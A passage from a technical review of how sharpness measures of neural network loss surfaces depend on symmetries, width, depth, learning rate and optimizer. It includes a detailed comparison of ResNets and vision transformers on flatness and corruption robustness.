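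Sharing keys between heads, another common way to save memory, removes more freedom. According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), the heads in a group then share one query-key freedom instead of each having their own. In a layer with 32 heads of size 128 in 8 groups, RoPE and grouping together cut the query-key freedom from 524,288 dimensions to 1,024.

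With RoPE, the 45° rotation in the 2×2 example is still harmless, but the scaling and the shear now change the network's output. Adaptive sharpness therefore misses the rotation and corrects for the scaling, even though the scaling is no longer a symmetry. Geodesic sharpness as da Silva and colleagues built it would wrongly exclude some directions that change a RoPE model's output, because it excludes every direction that mixes queries and keys. Their experiments avoid this problem because CLIP's vision transformer and BERT add position information to the input instead of rotating queries and keys.

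A correction can also fail because its designers missed a symmetry, though recent theory makes that less likely for attention. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves a theorem on when two multi-head attention layers compute the same function, with RoPE as a special case. According to *Your Query Is My Key* (2026), Wang and Wang had already listed all the symmetries of standard transformers, including transformers with RoPE, and checked that applying them preserves a model's outputs to machine precision.

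### Curvature that attention adds

Architecture also affects where the curvature comes from. The recursion that Walter and colleagues used to justify measuring only the last layer works for rectifier networks but not for attention. The reason is visible in the second derivative of the loss with respect to one layer's weights, which has two parts:

(slope of the output)² × (curvature of the loss) + (slope of the loss) × (curvature of the output)

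This is the version for a single weight and a single output. A ReLU network is piecewise linear in each layer's weights, so the second part is zero almost everywhere, and only curvature in the loss itself remains.

Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh (2024), in *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?*, derived the full Hessian of a self-attention layer with squared error. Its second part is zero for the value weights, as in a ReLU network, but generally nonzero for the query and key weights, because they act through the softmax, which is curved. In their formulas, curvature in the query weights grows with the square of the key weights, just as the curvature along a in the two-weight network is 2b².

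The extra part appears even in a small attention head that averages two tokens with values 1 and 0, giving the first a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−qk)), where q and k are single weights. Suppose the loss falls linearly with slope −1 as the output rises, so it has no curvature as a function of the output. At q = k = 1, the curvature along q is still 0.09. If the output were a·max(0, bx) instead, the curvature would be zero along both a and b.

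The extra part vanishes when the slope of the loss is zero, which happens at an exact fit with squared error and nearly happens for a confident correct answer under cross-entropy. It can matter for successful attacks, because past the decision boundary the loss for the correct label is steep but almost linear. The loss can then remain sharply curved in the query and key weights while relative flatness in the last layer is close to zero. GELU also breaks the recursion because it is curved.

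### No common unit between architectures

To compare a ResNet with a vision transformer, a researcher could now correct each network's sharpness for its own symmetries. The ResNet's sharpness would come from steps relative to individual weights, and the transformer's from steps relative to whole matrices, along curved paths. Each correction would remove the ambiguity it was designed for, but the two values would be in different units and so not directly comparable.

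In the BERT experiment, the same 35 networks have an adaptive sharpness of about 0.02, and a geodesic sharpness of about 7 under the scaled metric and about 5 under the product metric. These differences, as large as a factor of about 350, come from how each measure is constructed.

Even within a single construction, the scale of the metric is arbitrary. Da Silva and colleagues point out that multiplying a metric by a constant leaves the geodesics unchanged and only redefines the radius ρ. If we double all lengths, each step within the nominal radius is half as long, and every network's sharpness at a minimum of the loss falls to about a quarter. The ranking within the architecture stays the same. But if we double lengths for transformers and not for ResNets, transformers look about four times flatter relative to ResNets, and invariance gives no reason to prefer one constant over the other.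 The same problem arises within a transformer, because the combined measure adds the squared lengths of steps in attention and in the other layers with equal weight. A different weighting would be just as invariant to the attention symmetries but could change the ranking.

For a fixed architecture, correcting for every symmetry makes sharpness depend on the function a network computes, but networks with different architectures can compute the same function and still differ in sharpness. Both the two-weight network at (1, 1) and the one-weight network c·max(0, x) at c = 1 compute max(0, x), so they respond identically to every input and every attack. The adaptive sharpness is 4 for the first and 2 for the second, and no rescaling can change either number.

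## How network size, output scale and training settings move sharpness

By the adaptive measure, the function max(0, x) is twice as sharp when a network computes it with two weights instead of one. Widening a layer also changes the sharpness of a fixed function, raising it by some measures and lowering it by others.

### Widening the two-weight network

Take the two-weight network at a = b = 1 and replace its hidden unit with k identical copies. Each copy keeps the incoming weight of 1 and gets an outgoing weight of 1/k:

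f(x) = a₁·max(0, b₁x) + … + a_k·max(0, b_k x), with every bᵢ = 1 and every aᵢ = 1/k

Each copy contributes 1/k of the original output, so the sum is still max(0, x) for every input. All these networks are therefore equally robust to any change in the input.

At x = 1, the output changes at a rate of bᵢ = 1 with each outgoing weight and aᵢ = 1/k with each incoming one. When a squared-error fit is exact, the curvature along a weight is twice the square of this slope. There are k weights of each type, so

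trace of the Hessian = 2(k · 1² + k · (1/k)²) = 2(k + 1/k)

Adaptive sharpness multiplies each slope by the size of the weight. The outgoing weights have a slope of 1 and a size of 1/k, and the incoming weights have a slope of 1/k and a size of 1. All 2k weights therefore have a corrected slope of 1/k, and

adaptive trace = 2 · 2k · (1/k)² = 4/k

In both cases all the curvature lies in a single direction, so each trace is also the largest eigenvalue.

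A researcher can also limit each weight's relative change separately, instead of limiting the combined length of all the changes. If every weight can change by up to a fraction ρ of its size, the most damaging choice raises them all by ρ. Every product aᵢbᵢ then grows by a factor of (1 + ρ)², and so does the output, whatever k is:

largest rise in loss = ((1 + ρ)² − 1)² ≈ 4ρ²

| Measure | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
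|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 4 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Mean rise in loss, random change of total length 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0063 | 0.0053 |
| Adaptive trace | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Largest rise in loss, each weight changing by up to 10% | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Relative flatness of the last layer | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The widest network is the sharpest by the Hessian trace but the flattest by the adaptive trace. The mean rise in loss comes from the same Hessian, but it falls with width because it divides the trace by the number of weights. The adaptive trace falls because a single limit applies to all the weights combined. If the weights are equal in size, each of two can use 71% of the limit, but each of eight can use only 35%.

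The ordinary trace increases because of how the weights are scaled. Setting every incoming and outgoing weight to 1/√k leaves the function unchanged and returns the trace to 4, its lowest possible value at any width. The adaptive trace is 4/k before and after this rescaling, so a measure that is invariant to rescaling is not necessarily comparable between widths.

Two measures stay constant in the table only because the copies are equal. Two hidden units with outgoing weights of 2 and −1 also compute max(0, x), because 2 − 1 = 1. Their relative flatness is 20, compared with 2 for equal copies, and changing each weight by up to 10% can raise the loss by 0.37 instead of 0.044. Rescaling units cannot turn one of these networks into the other, because it never changes a product aᵢbᵢ. Wider networks have more units whose outputs can partly cancel in this way.

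Andriushchenko and colleagues used the per-weight limit in their main experiments, but still compared only networks of the same width and depth.

### The number of weights

Sharpness measured with random noise also depends on network size. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on each of d weights has a typical length of σ√d. *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (Chen, Hsieh and Gong, 2021) lists 25 million weights for a ResNet-50 and 87 million for the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Noise of 0.01 per weight has a length of about 50 in the ResNet and 93 in the transformer. If the average curvature per weight were the same in both, this noise would raise the transformer's loss about 3.5 times as much as the ResNet's.

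Giving both networks noise of the same total length creates a different bias. At a length of 50, the noise on each of the transformer's weights is only 0.0054, and the mean rise in loss depends on the average curvature per weight. Weights that do nothing lower this average. For example, suppose the two-weight network gains a hidden unit with an incoming weight of −1 and an outgoing weight of 0. The function is unchanged and the trace is still 4, but the number of weights doubles to four, so the mean rise in loss halves.

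Useless weights don't affect worst-case sharpness at a fixed perturbation length, because the worst perturbation can leave them unchanged. But replacing one unit with four copies still raises this sharpness from 4 to 8.5, measured as an eigenvalue. Noise proportional to each weight's size has a typical length that depends on the size of the weights rather than their number, but the rise in loss it causes falls as 1/k when k copies replace one unit.

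### Depth

Suppose a network of depth D multiplies max(0, x) by D weights in a row, all equal to 1. The output has a slope of 1 with respect to each weight, so the ordinary trace and the adaptive trace are both 2D. If each weight can change by up to 10%, the largest rise in loss is (1.1^D − 1)², which is 0.010 for one weight, 0.044 for two and 0.110 for three. This rise grows slightly faster than the square of the depth.

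The Fisher–Rao norm includes the number of layers as a factor. Mason-Williams and colleagues count 21 layers for ResNet-18, 18 for VGG-19 and 26 for their vision transformer. If all three networks gave identical outputs on every training image, the transformer would still look 24% sharper than the ResNet and 44% sharper than the VGG.

The layer count is partly a convention. Three of the ResNet's 21 layers are on shortcuts that run alongside the main path, and counting only the 18 layers its name refers to would lower its norm by 14%.

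Deeper networks are not always sharper, however. In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) derived the lowest possible Hessian trace for a linear network with D layers that fits a linear target, using half the squared error as the loss:

lowest trace = D · s^(2(D−1)/D) · c^(1/D)

Here s measures the size of the target function on the training inputs, and c is the number of outputs times the total variance of the inputs. The formula does not depend on width, as long as every layer is wide enough to represent the target.

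The effect of depth on sharpness depends on s. In the chain of weights with the full squared error, the lowest trace for a target output of 1 is 2 with one weight, 4 with two and 6 with three. For a target of 0.1, it is 2, 0.4 and 0.28, so the deeper networks can be flatter. The adaptive trace grows in proportion to depth for both targets. The size of the outputs that a task requires can therefore affect whether a deep network is sharper than a shallow one.

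### What one SAM radius perturbs

SAM and many sharpness measures use one radius for all the weights together. In the widened example with k hidden units, SAM's uphill step close to the minimum changes each weight in proportion to its slope, which is 1 for the outgoing weights and 1/k for the incoming ones. The outgoing weights therefore account for k²/(k² + 1) of the step's effect on the output. This share rises from 50% with one hidden unit to 80% with two, 94% with four and 99.99% with a hundred.

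The total change in the output is about ρ√(k + 1/k), so a fixed radius ρ has a larger effect as the network widens. Shrinking the radius in proportion to 1/√k prevents this, but the first layer then contributes almost nothing to the change in wide networks.

Haas, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *µP2*, proved a general version of this for fully connected networks. They considered networks of width n with a radius proportional to n^(−d), where d is a constant:

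- If d is less than 1/2, the perturbed output grows without limit as the network widens.
- If d is more than 1/2, the perturbation stops having any effect, and SAM turns into SGD.
- If d is exactly 1/2, only the last layer receives an effective perturbation.

No single perturbation radius works for every layer, so Haas and colleagues scale the perturbation separately for each type of layer, making it grow with network width at the same rate as the weights. They measure both by the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector.

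They tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 with three-layer networks up to 16,384 units wide. Even at moderate widths, ordinary SAM trained in almost the same way as a version that perturbed only the last layer. SAM consistently beat SGD with a separate radius for each layer, but not with one radius for all layers.

The correction made much less difference in a ResNet-18 with four times the usual width. Accuracy was 97.19% with one radius and 97.23% with separate radii, both about one percentage point above SGD. The theory assumes that training time and batch size stay fixed as width grows. Haas and colleagues found that the best learning rate and radius sometimes carried over from narrow to wide networks set up in the standard way, even though the theory predicts unstable outputs in that case.

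A sharpness score based on SAM's uphill step may therefore describe mostly the last layer of a wide network but several layers of a narrow one. According to Haas and colleagues, perturbations scaled relative to each layer's size instead affect only the hidden layers of a very wide network, while elementwise adaptive perturbations affect all layers. In the widened example, an elementwise adaptive step changes all 2k weights by the same percentage, so both layers contribute equally.

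### One radius, different rises in loss

Sharpness measured at a fixed radius also reflects slope as well as curvature until training reaches a minimum. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits the rise in loss after SAM's uphill step into a slope term, ρ‖g‖ (the radius times the gradient's length), and a curvature term. With a radius of 0.05, a gradient of length 1 and a curvature of 20 along the step, the slope contributes 0.05 and the curvature 0.025. If the gradient's length later shrinks to 0.01, the slope contributes 0.0005 while the curvature still contributes 0.025.

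Their method, LE-SAM, chooses the radius as σ/‖g‖, which makes the slope term equal a fixed budget σ. The curvature term is then

½σ² · gᵀHg / ‖g‖⁴

This expression does not depend on the arbitrary unit of length in weight space, because multiplying all lengths by a constant changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor. It still depends on the relative scale of different layers, and it is undefined at a minimum, where g is zero. LE-SAM itself adds a small constant to ‖g‖ and caps the radius, so it is only approximately independent of the unit.

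### Output scale and logit normalization

With cross-entropy, growing confidence lowers elementwise adaptive sharpness as well as ordinary curvature. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that after a linear model has fitted every training example, its adaptive sharpness keeps falling as its weights grow.

Sharpness depends on how long a network is trained. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained a small fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and tracked its sharpness, measured as the largest Hessian eigenvalue. With squared error, sharpness rose for nearly the whole of training. With cross-entropy, it fell towards the end, as the scores for the correct classes moved further above the rest. Yet over the same period the outputs became more sensitive to the weights, by a measure based on the outputs'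 gradients.

Logit normalization removes the overall scale of the outputs. Andriushchenko and colleagues, who credit the method to Tsuzuku and colleagues (2020), divide the K logits for each image by their standard deviation before computing the loss:

f̃ = f / √((1/K) Σ (fⱼ − mean of f)²)

In the three-class example, the logits (6, 0, 0) have a standard deviation of 2.83, and dividing by it gives (2.12, 0, 0). The doubled logits, (12, 0, 0), normalize to the same values, so scaling the last layer no longer changes the loss. Adaptive perturbations scale along with the weights, so adaptive sharpness doesn't change either.

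However, training minimized the original loss, not the normalized one. A network at a minimum of the original loss usually has a nonzero gradient under the normalized loss, and when the radius is small, that gradient accounts for most of the worst-case sharpness.

Normalization also works image by image, so it discards real differences in a network's confidence between images. The logits (0.06, 0, 0) become (2.12, 0, 0) as well, although the network gave the three classes almost equal probabilities. When the logits are nearly equal, the division greatly magnifies small changes in them, which can make the network look very sharp on that image.

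The result also depends on the number of classes. After normalization, the highest probability a class can reach is 81% with three classes and 76% with ten, but almost exactly 100% with a thousand. Curvature can therefore still nearly vanish in a confident thousand-class network, but not in a ten-class one, so normalization doesn't put CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks on a common scale. It also doesn't remove the effects of width and depth, because these come from how many weights produce the logits.

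### The learning rate sets a limit

Sharpness also depends on the learning rate, even when the architecture and dataset are fixed. Near a minimum with curvature λ in some direction, a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum along that direction by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots by more than the last. Gradient descent therefore can't settle at a minimum where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is above 2/η.

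In the two-weight network at a learning rate of 0.4, gradient descent can settle only at minima whose largest eigenvalue is below 5. That eigenvalue is 2(a² + b²), so a must be between about 0.71 and 1.41. Above a learning rate of 0.5, gradient descent can't settle at any minimum, because none has a largest eigenvalue below 4. With four copies of the hidden unit, the largest eigenvalue is 8.5, so the minimum is stable only at learning rates below about 0.24.

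Cohen and colleagues found that during full-batch gradient descent, the largest eigenvalue tends to rise until it reaches the limit of 2/η, then hovers there or slightly above. The training loss fluctuates from step to step but falls over longer periods. They call this regime the edge of stability. When they lowered the learning rate partway through a run, raising the limit from 200 to 300, the eigenvalue immediately began to rise towards the new limit.

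Without the limit set by step size, networks would vary greatly in how sharp they become. When a VGG network was trained on CIFAR-10 with extremely small steps, the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian rose from 6.3 to a peak of about 2,228. Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness increased less in wider networks, in shallower ones and on easier tasks.

The limit can hide such differences between architectures. Suppose that, with very small steps, network A would end with an eigenvalue of 100 and network B with 2,000, and that each ends at the limit if the limit is lower:

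| Learning rate | Limit, 2/η | Network A | Network B | B ÷ A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 4,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 |

Depending on the learning rate, network B looks twenty times as sharp as network A, twice as sharp, or equally sharp. Training both networks at the same learning rate doesn't solve this, because at a high rate the measured sharpness mostly reflects the limit that the rate imposes.

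### Learning rate, weight size and test error

In *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026) trained fully connected networks, a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer with full-batch gradient descent at many learning rates. Each network always started from the same weights and was trained to the same loss. In all of them, the final sharpness and the size of the weights hardly changed below a critical learning rate. Above it, sharpness fell roughly in inverse proportion to the learning rate, while the weights grew. The critical rate is about 2 divided by the highest sharpness that training with tiny steps would reach, so it depends on the architecture, the data, the starting weights and the loss at which training stops.

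Matveev and colleagues report that the trade-off between small weights and low curvature persists with measures that are invariant to rescaling. This suggests that the trade-off isn't just an effect of rescaling, which can enlarge the weights and lower the curvature while leaving adaptive sharpness unchanged. Test error was often lowest at intermediate learning rates, where the weights weren't the smallest and the minimum wasn't the flattest.

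Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, showed that the 2/η limit, where η is the learning rate, can change sharpness without improving test accuracy. They trained a VGG-11 without BatchNorm on CIFAR-10 until it reached 99% training accuracy. With batches of 5,000, the largest Hessian eigenvalue ended close to the limit, so higher learning rates gave flatter minima, but beyond some point test accuracy stopped improving. With batches of 100, higher learning rates lowered the eigenvalue and raised test accuracy. Raising batch size and learning rate in proportion also lowered the eigenvalue but left test accuracy unchanged.

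These experiments measured test accuracy, not robustness, but they matter for robustness studies because they show that a difference in the largest eigenvalue may be due only to a difference in learning rate.

### Small batches, SAM and label noise

Cohen and colleagues note that under small-batch SGD, sharpness does not level off at a fixed value such as 2/η, though higher learning rates and smaller batches keep it lower.

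Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, derived a bound for SAM with small batches. Near a perfect fit with squared error, and under several simplifying assumptions, training can be stable only if

λmax ≤ (bΓ / 2ρη²)^(1/3)

where b is the batch size and Γ is an upper limit on the average length of the gradient during training. If Γ stays the same, doubling the radius ρ lowers the bound by 21%, and doubling the learning rate lowers it by 37%. But Γ itself varies with the architecture and the training settings, so the bound can't predict how two architectures will compare.

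Deng and Pang trained 900 ResNet-18s and VGG-19s on CIFAR-100 with different batch sizes, learning rates and SAM radii. The largest eigenvalue was consistently smaller at larger radii, though accuracy could fall if the radius was too large. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and found that a larger radius went with much higher relative flatness, a measure that is higher for sharper minima. The datasets differ, and the two results need not conflict anyway, because less certain predictions can raise relative flatness in the last layer while the largest eigenvalue of the whole network falls.

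Noise in the training labels can also determine the sharpness that SGD reaches. Xu and colleagues studied this in their deep linear networks, where many minima have the same loss but differ in sharpness. They treat SGD at small learning rates as minimizing the loss plus a small penalty on the squared length of the batch gradients. Among these minima, SGD then moves toward those where the gradient varies least from batch to batch. These are the flattest minima only if the label noise is equally strong in all outputs.

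For example, suppose that a two-layer linear network learns to copy two independent inputs of equal variance to two outputs. The lowest possible trace is 8, and according to the formula that Xu and colleagues derived, SGD reaches it if both outputs have equally noisy labels. If the noise in one output has ten times the standard deviation of the noise in the other, SGD ends at a trace of 18.7, and with a hundred times, it ends at 146, although the target function is the same in all three cases.

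Xu and colleagues also found that uneven label noise led to sharper solutions in small nonlinear networks, including transformers. When they switched from SGD to full-batch gradient descent during training, the sharpening stopped, as their theory predicts.

### Momentum and Adam

The stability limit also depends on the optimizer. Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. Cohen and colleagues give these limits for the two common versions:

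Polyak momentum: (2 + 2β)/η

Nesterov momentum: (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η)

With a learning rate of 0.01 and β = 0.9, the limit on sharpness is 380 for Polyak momentum and 136 for Nesterov momentum, compared with 200 for plain gradient descent. In full-batch experiments, sharpness rose to the limit for each method and then levelled off. Two training runs that both use "momentum 0.9" can therefore differ almost threefold in sharpness, depending on the type of momentum.

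Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients. This division is called preconditioning, and stability depends on the preconditioned Hessian, which is the Hessian after the same division. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) reports that in full-batch training with Adam at its usual momentum setting, the largest eigenvalue of the preconditioned Hessian typically settles at 38/η, where η is the learning rate.

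The limit on preconditioned sharpness still allows the largest eigenvalue of the ordinary Hessian to vary. In a network with one weight and a learning rate of 0.001, the preconditioned limit is 38,000. The ordinary curvature can then reach 380 if the weight's recent gradients have a typical size of 0.01, or 3,800 if their typical size is 0.1. According to *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, ordinary sharpness can keep rising while the preconditioned value stays at its limit, because Adam's estimates of gradient size adjust to the steeper surface. In experiments matched for training speed, Adam reached sharper regions than gradient descent with momentum.

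Researchers usually train ResNets with SGD and vision transformers with Adam, so when a transformer looks sharper than a ResNet, the optimizer may account for some of the difference. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* raises this concern. Reporting the preconditioned eigenvalue for both would not help, because it mainly reflects each optimizer's stability limit.

Training both architectures with SGD removes the difference in optimizer but puts the transformer at a disadvantage. When Chen, Hsieh and Gong trained a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet with SGD, it reached 71.5% accuracy, about three points less than with Adam, and a less accurate network is usually less robust. It would be fairer to train each architecture with both optimizers at several learning rates, and check whether sharpness differs more between architectures than between training settings within each architecture.

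## What comparisons between ResNets, vision transformers and other architectures found

Two studies compared the sharpness of ResNets and vision transformers and reached opposite conclusions. Chen, Hsieh and Gong found that vision transformers end training at much sharper points than ResNets, while Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, found that vision transformers have flatter loss surfaces.

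### Six models trained on ImageNet

Chen, Hsieh and Gong trained three architectures with and without SAM: ResNet-152, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and Mixer-B/16, which combines information from different image patches through fully connected layers instead of convolution or attention. They computed the largest Hessian eigenvalue on a tenth of the training images. They also added random noise to the weights 1,000 times and averaged the resulting training loss. ImageNet-C accuracy here is the average over 19 kinds of damage at five severities.

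| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Training loss | Training loss under weight noise | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 179.8 | 0.86 | 2.39 | 78.5% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-152, SAM | 42.0 | 0.90 | 2.16 | 79.3% | 52.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 738.8 | 0.65 | 6.66 | 74.6% | 46.6% |
| ViT-B/16, SAM | 20.9 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 79.9% | 56.5% |
| Mixer-B/16 | 1,644.4 | 0.45 | 7.78 | 66.4% | 33.8% |
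| Mixer-B/16, SAM | 22.5 | 0.97 | 1.01 | 77.4% | 48.8% |

The six models form 15 pairs, and the flatter model, meaning the one with the smaller eigenvalue, is more robust to corruption in 13 of them. These include all three pairs that compare a model with its own SAM-trained version, and 10 of the 12 pairs that compare different architectures. Both exceptions involve the SAM-trained Mixer, which is flatter than either ResNet but less robust.

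SAM's settings help explain these exceptions. Chen, Hsieh and Gong chose the radius that gave each architecture the best results, which was 0.02 for ResNet-152, 0.2 for ViT-B/16 and 0.6 for Mixer-B/16. SAM cut the largest eigenvalue about 4-fold in the ResNet, 35-fold in the transformer and 73-fold in the Mixer. The Mixer may be flatter than the ResNet because it was trained with a radius 30 times as large.

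Larger weights explain little of this flattening. SAM made the Mixer's weight vector about twice as long and the transformer's 1.3 times as long. Even if rescaling all the weights left a network's output unchanged, this growth would lower curvature only 3.9-fold in the Mixer and 1.7-fold in the transformer.

Clean accuracy predicts robustness better than flatness does, since it orders all 15 pairs of models correctly. One can test whether flatness improves on that prediction by fitting a straight line to the six models' clean and corrupted accuracies. The flatter model does better relative to this line in only 8 of the 15 pairs, about as many as expected by chance. Six models make this a weak test, but the table alone gives little reason to think that flatness adds information.

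### Robustness at similar clean accuracy

Chen, Hsieh and Gong also report clean and corrupted accuracy for 18 networks trained with SAM, and SAM's gain in each accuracy. Subtracting the gains gives the results without SAM, so we can compare networks with similar clean accuracy.

| Network | SAM | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | No | 74.6% | 46.6% |
| ViT-B/32 | Yes | 73.6% | 50.7% |
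| ResNet-152, double width | No | 79.3% | 50.8% |
| ResNet-152 | Yes | 79.3% | 52.2% |
| Mixer-B/16 | No | 66.4% | 33.8% |
| Mixer-S/32 | Yes | 66.7% | 39.3% |

The SAM-trained ViT-B/32, which divides images into larger patches than ViT-B/16, was a point less accurate on clean images but four points more accurate on corrupted ones. Without SAM, it was worse than ViT-B/16 on both. The ResNet gained less. The Mixer had about a quarter of its advantage before SAM, because Mixer-S/32 scored 35.2% on corrupted images without it.

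SAM therefore improves corruption robustness by more than clean accuracy would predict, at least in transformers, but it hardly changed the drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images in the ResNet-18s that Mason-Williams and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. The improvement doesn't establish that flatness is responsible, because SAM may change other properties of a network, and the published eigenvalues cover only a few of these 18 networks.

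SAM also made adversarially trained networks more robust, and clean accuracy can't explain this gain either. Chen, Hsieh and Gong trained networks against perturbations of up to 2/255 per pixel and tested them with a ten-step PGD attack. Adding SAM raised ResNet-152's accuracy under attack from 59.2% to 61.0%, while its clean accuracy fell from 75.5% to 75.1%. ViT-B/16's accuracy under attack rose from 54.3% to 62.0%, which took it from 4.9 points behind the ResNet to 1.0 point ahead.

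### The opposite ranking

Park and Kim mainly compared a ResNet-50 with ViT-Ti, a small vision transformer. The captions of their main curvature plots don't name a dataset, but the surrounding experiments use CIFAR-100. Almost everything about the measurement differs from the ImageNet study:

| | Study that found transformers sharper | Study that found transformers flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | ImageNet | Probably CIFAR-100 |
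| Augmentation | Random crops and flips | Strong distortions, blended images and softened labels |
| Optimizer | SGD for the ResNet, AdamW for the transformer | AdamW for both |
| Weight decay | 0.001 for the ResNet, 0.3 for the transformer | 0.05 for both |
| Length of training | 90 epochs for the ResNet, 300 for the transformer | 300 epochs for both |
| Loss measured | Training loss | Training loss on augmented images, plus a penalty on large weights |
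| Stage of training | End | End of warm-up and epochs 100, 200 and 300 |
| Curvature measure | Largest eigenvalue over a tenth of the training images | Five largest eigenvalues of each batch of 16 images, pooled |

Here AdamW is a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient step.

Park and Kim found that the transformer's eigenvalues were smaller in magnitude throughout training, but more of them were negative, which means the loss curves downwards in some directions. They conclude that self-attention flattens the loss surface but also makes it less convex, which hinders training on small datasets.

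### What could explain the conflict

The optimizer is one plausible cause of the gap. Adam can lead to sharper regions than gradient descent with momentum (see the previous section), and the ImageNet study used SGD only for the ResNet. Chen, Hsieh and Gong did train a ViT-B/16 with SGD, but they report only its accuracy, not its largest eigenvalue, which would have shown how much of the gap came from the optimizer.

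Weight decay also matters a great deal. Chen, Hsieh and Gong varied it for ViT-B/16 without SAM:

| Weight decay | Length of the weight vector | Largest eigenvalue | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 339.8 | 507.4 | 74.2% |
| 0.3 | 269.3 | 738.8 | 74.6% |
| 0.4 | 236.7 | 1,548.9 | 74.7% |
| 0.5 | 211.8 | 2,251.7 | 74.4% |

The eigenvalue rises 4.4-fold while accuracy stays within half a point. This is larger than the gap in the main comparison, where the transformer's eigenvalue was 4.1 times the ResNet's. Smaller weight norms could account for a 2.6-fold rise if all the weights could be rescaled freely, so scale probably explains only part of the effect.

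When Chen, Hsieh and Gong trained ViT-B/16 with strong augmentation, its largest eigenvalue rose from 738.8 to 1,659.3, but its training loss under weight noise fell from 6.66 to 1.23. Its eigenvalue was then nine times that of the ordinary ResNet-152, yet its loss under noise was only about half as high. Augmentation may not be the only cause, because they also changed the learning rate, weight decay and other regularization for this run. Park and Kim found smaller eigenvalues with strong augmentation, so this result doesn't directly explain theirs, but it shows that the ranking of architectures by sharpness can depend on the measure.

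Park and Kim argue that measuring curvature on clean images without the weight penalty gives incorrect results, because training minimizes the penalized loss on augmented images. That is a good reason to measure the loss that training minimized, but the penalty can't explain the conflict in eigenvalues. A penalty proportional to the squared length of the weights adds the same constant to every eigenvalue, and both networks used the same weight decay, so the constant is the same for both.

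The penalty has a larger effect on plots of the loss surface, where it grows as the weights move away from zero. Park and Kim note that it determines the shape of the surface for Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows. The smooth bowl in that plot therefore reflects the size of Swin's weights more than its predictions.

Pooling eigenvalues from small batches, instead of computing them on the whole dataset, could alone reverse a ranking of networks by sharpness. Suppose network A has a curvature of 10 on each of 100 batches, always in a different perpendicular direction, while network B has a curvature of 5 on every batch, always in the same direction. A is twice as sharp as B on each batch. But in the average loss over all the batches, A's largest eigenvalue is only 0.1, because each of its steep directions comes from a single batch, while B's is still 5. A transformer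 could therefore have smaller eigenvalues than another network on each batch but a larger one on the whole dataset.

Other differences are less promising explanations:

- **Stage of training.** Park and Kim found smaller eigenvalues for the transformer at the end of training too.
- **Size.** In their experiments, transformers with more attention heads were flatter early in training. Quadrupling the number of heads roughly halved the average positive eigenvalue. On that evidence, ViT-B/16 should be flatter than the tiny transformer.
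- **Confidence.** In the ImageNet study, the transformer had a lower training loss than the ResNet. Under cross-entropy, a more confident fit usually lowers curvature, so this difference should have made the transformer look flatter.

Optimizer, weight decay, augmentation and small batches remain the best candidates. Separating their effects would require applying both measurements to the same trained networks and then changing one training setting at a time.

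### Flat attention layers in a sharp transformer

The two studies may disagree less about attention itself than about whole networks. Chen, Hsieh and Gong also computed the largest eigenvalue for each part of ViT-B/16. It was 180 for the attention layers, 281 for the fully connected layers between them and 300 for the layer that converts image patches into vectors. Attention was therefore the flattest of these components, even though the whole transformer was sharper than the ResNet.

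They also removed the softmax from attention, so the scores no longer had to be positive and add up to 1. The largest eigenvalue of the whole network rose from 738.8 to 1,236.2, and accuracy fell from 74.6% to 70.5%. Ordinary attention may therefore make a transformer flatter than a less constrained way of combining patches would.

Park and Kim replaced some convolutional blocks in a ResNet-50 with attention blocks. The hybrid had fewer large Hessian eigenvalues early in training and outperformed ordinary convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 and its corrupted version. This supports the hypothesis that flatness improves robustness, but attention also averages information from neighbouring parts of an image, which can remove noise directly.

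Plain vision transformers did worse than convolutional networks in the same experiment. If the transformers were flatter there, as the curvature plots suggest, the flatter architecture did worse, whereas the flatter ResNet did better in the ImageNet study. Park and Kim also found that ResNets are vulnerable to high-frequency noise, such as fine grain, while transformers are vulnerable to low-frequency noise, which varies slowly across the image. A single sharpness value for each network can't predict both results.

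### Robust networks from other groups

The strongest evidence that sharpness and robustness are also related in other architectures comes from Stutz and colleagues. They tested eight adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. Many were Wide ResNets rather than the ResNet-18 used in their own experiments. They report that the eight networks were consistently flatter and more robust than their own, and conclude that their findings extend to these models.

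Other groups trained the networks, so Stutz and colleagues could not have tuned them to fit the trend. Their sharpness measure scales each layer's perturbation to the size of its weights, which avoids some of the problems with Hessian eigenvalues. All eight networks had an average-case sharpness of 0.70 or less, and none combined a sharp robust loss with high robustness.

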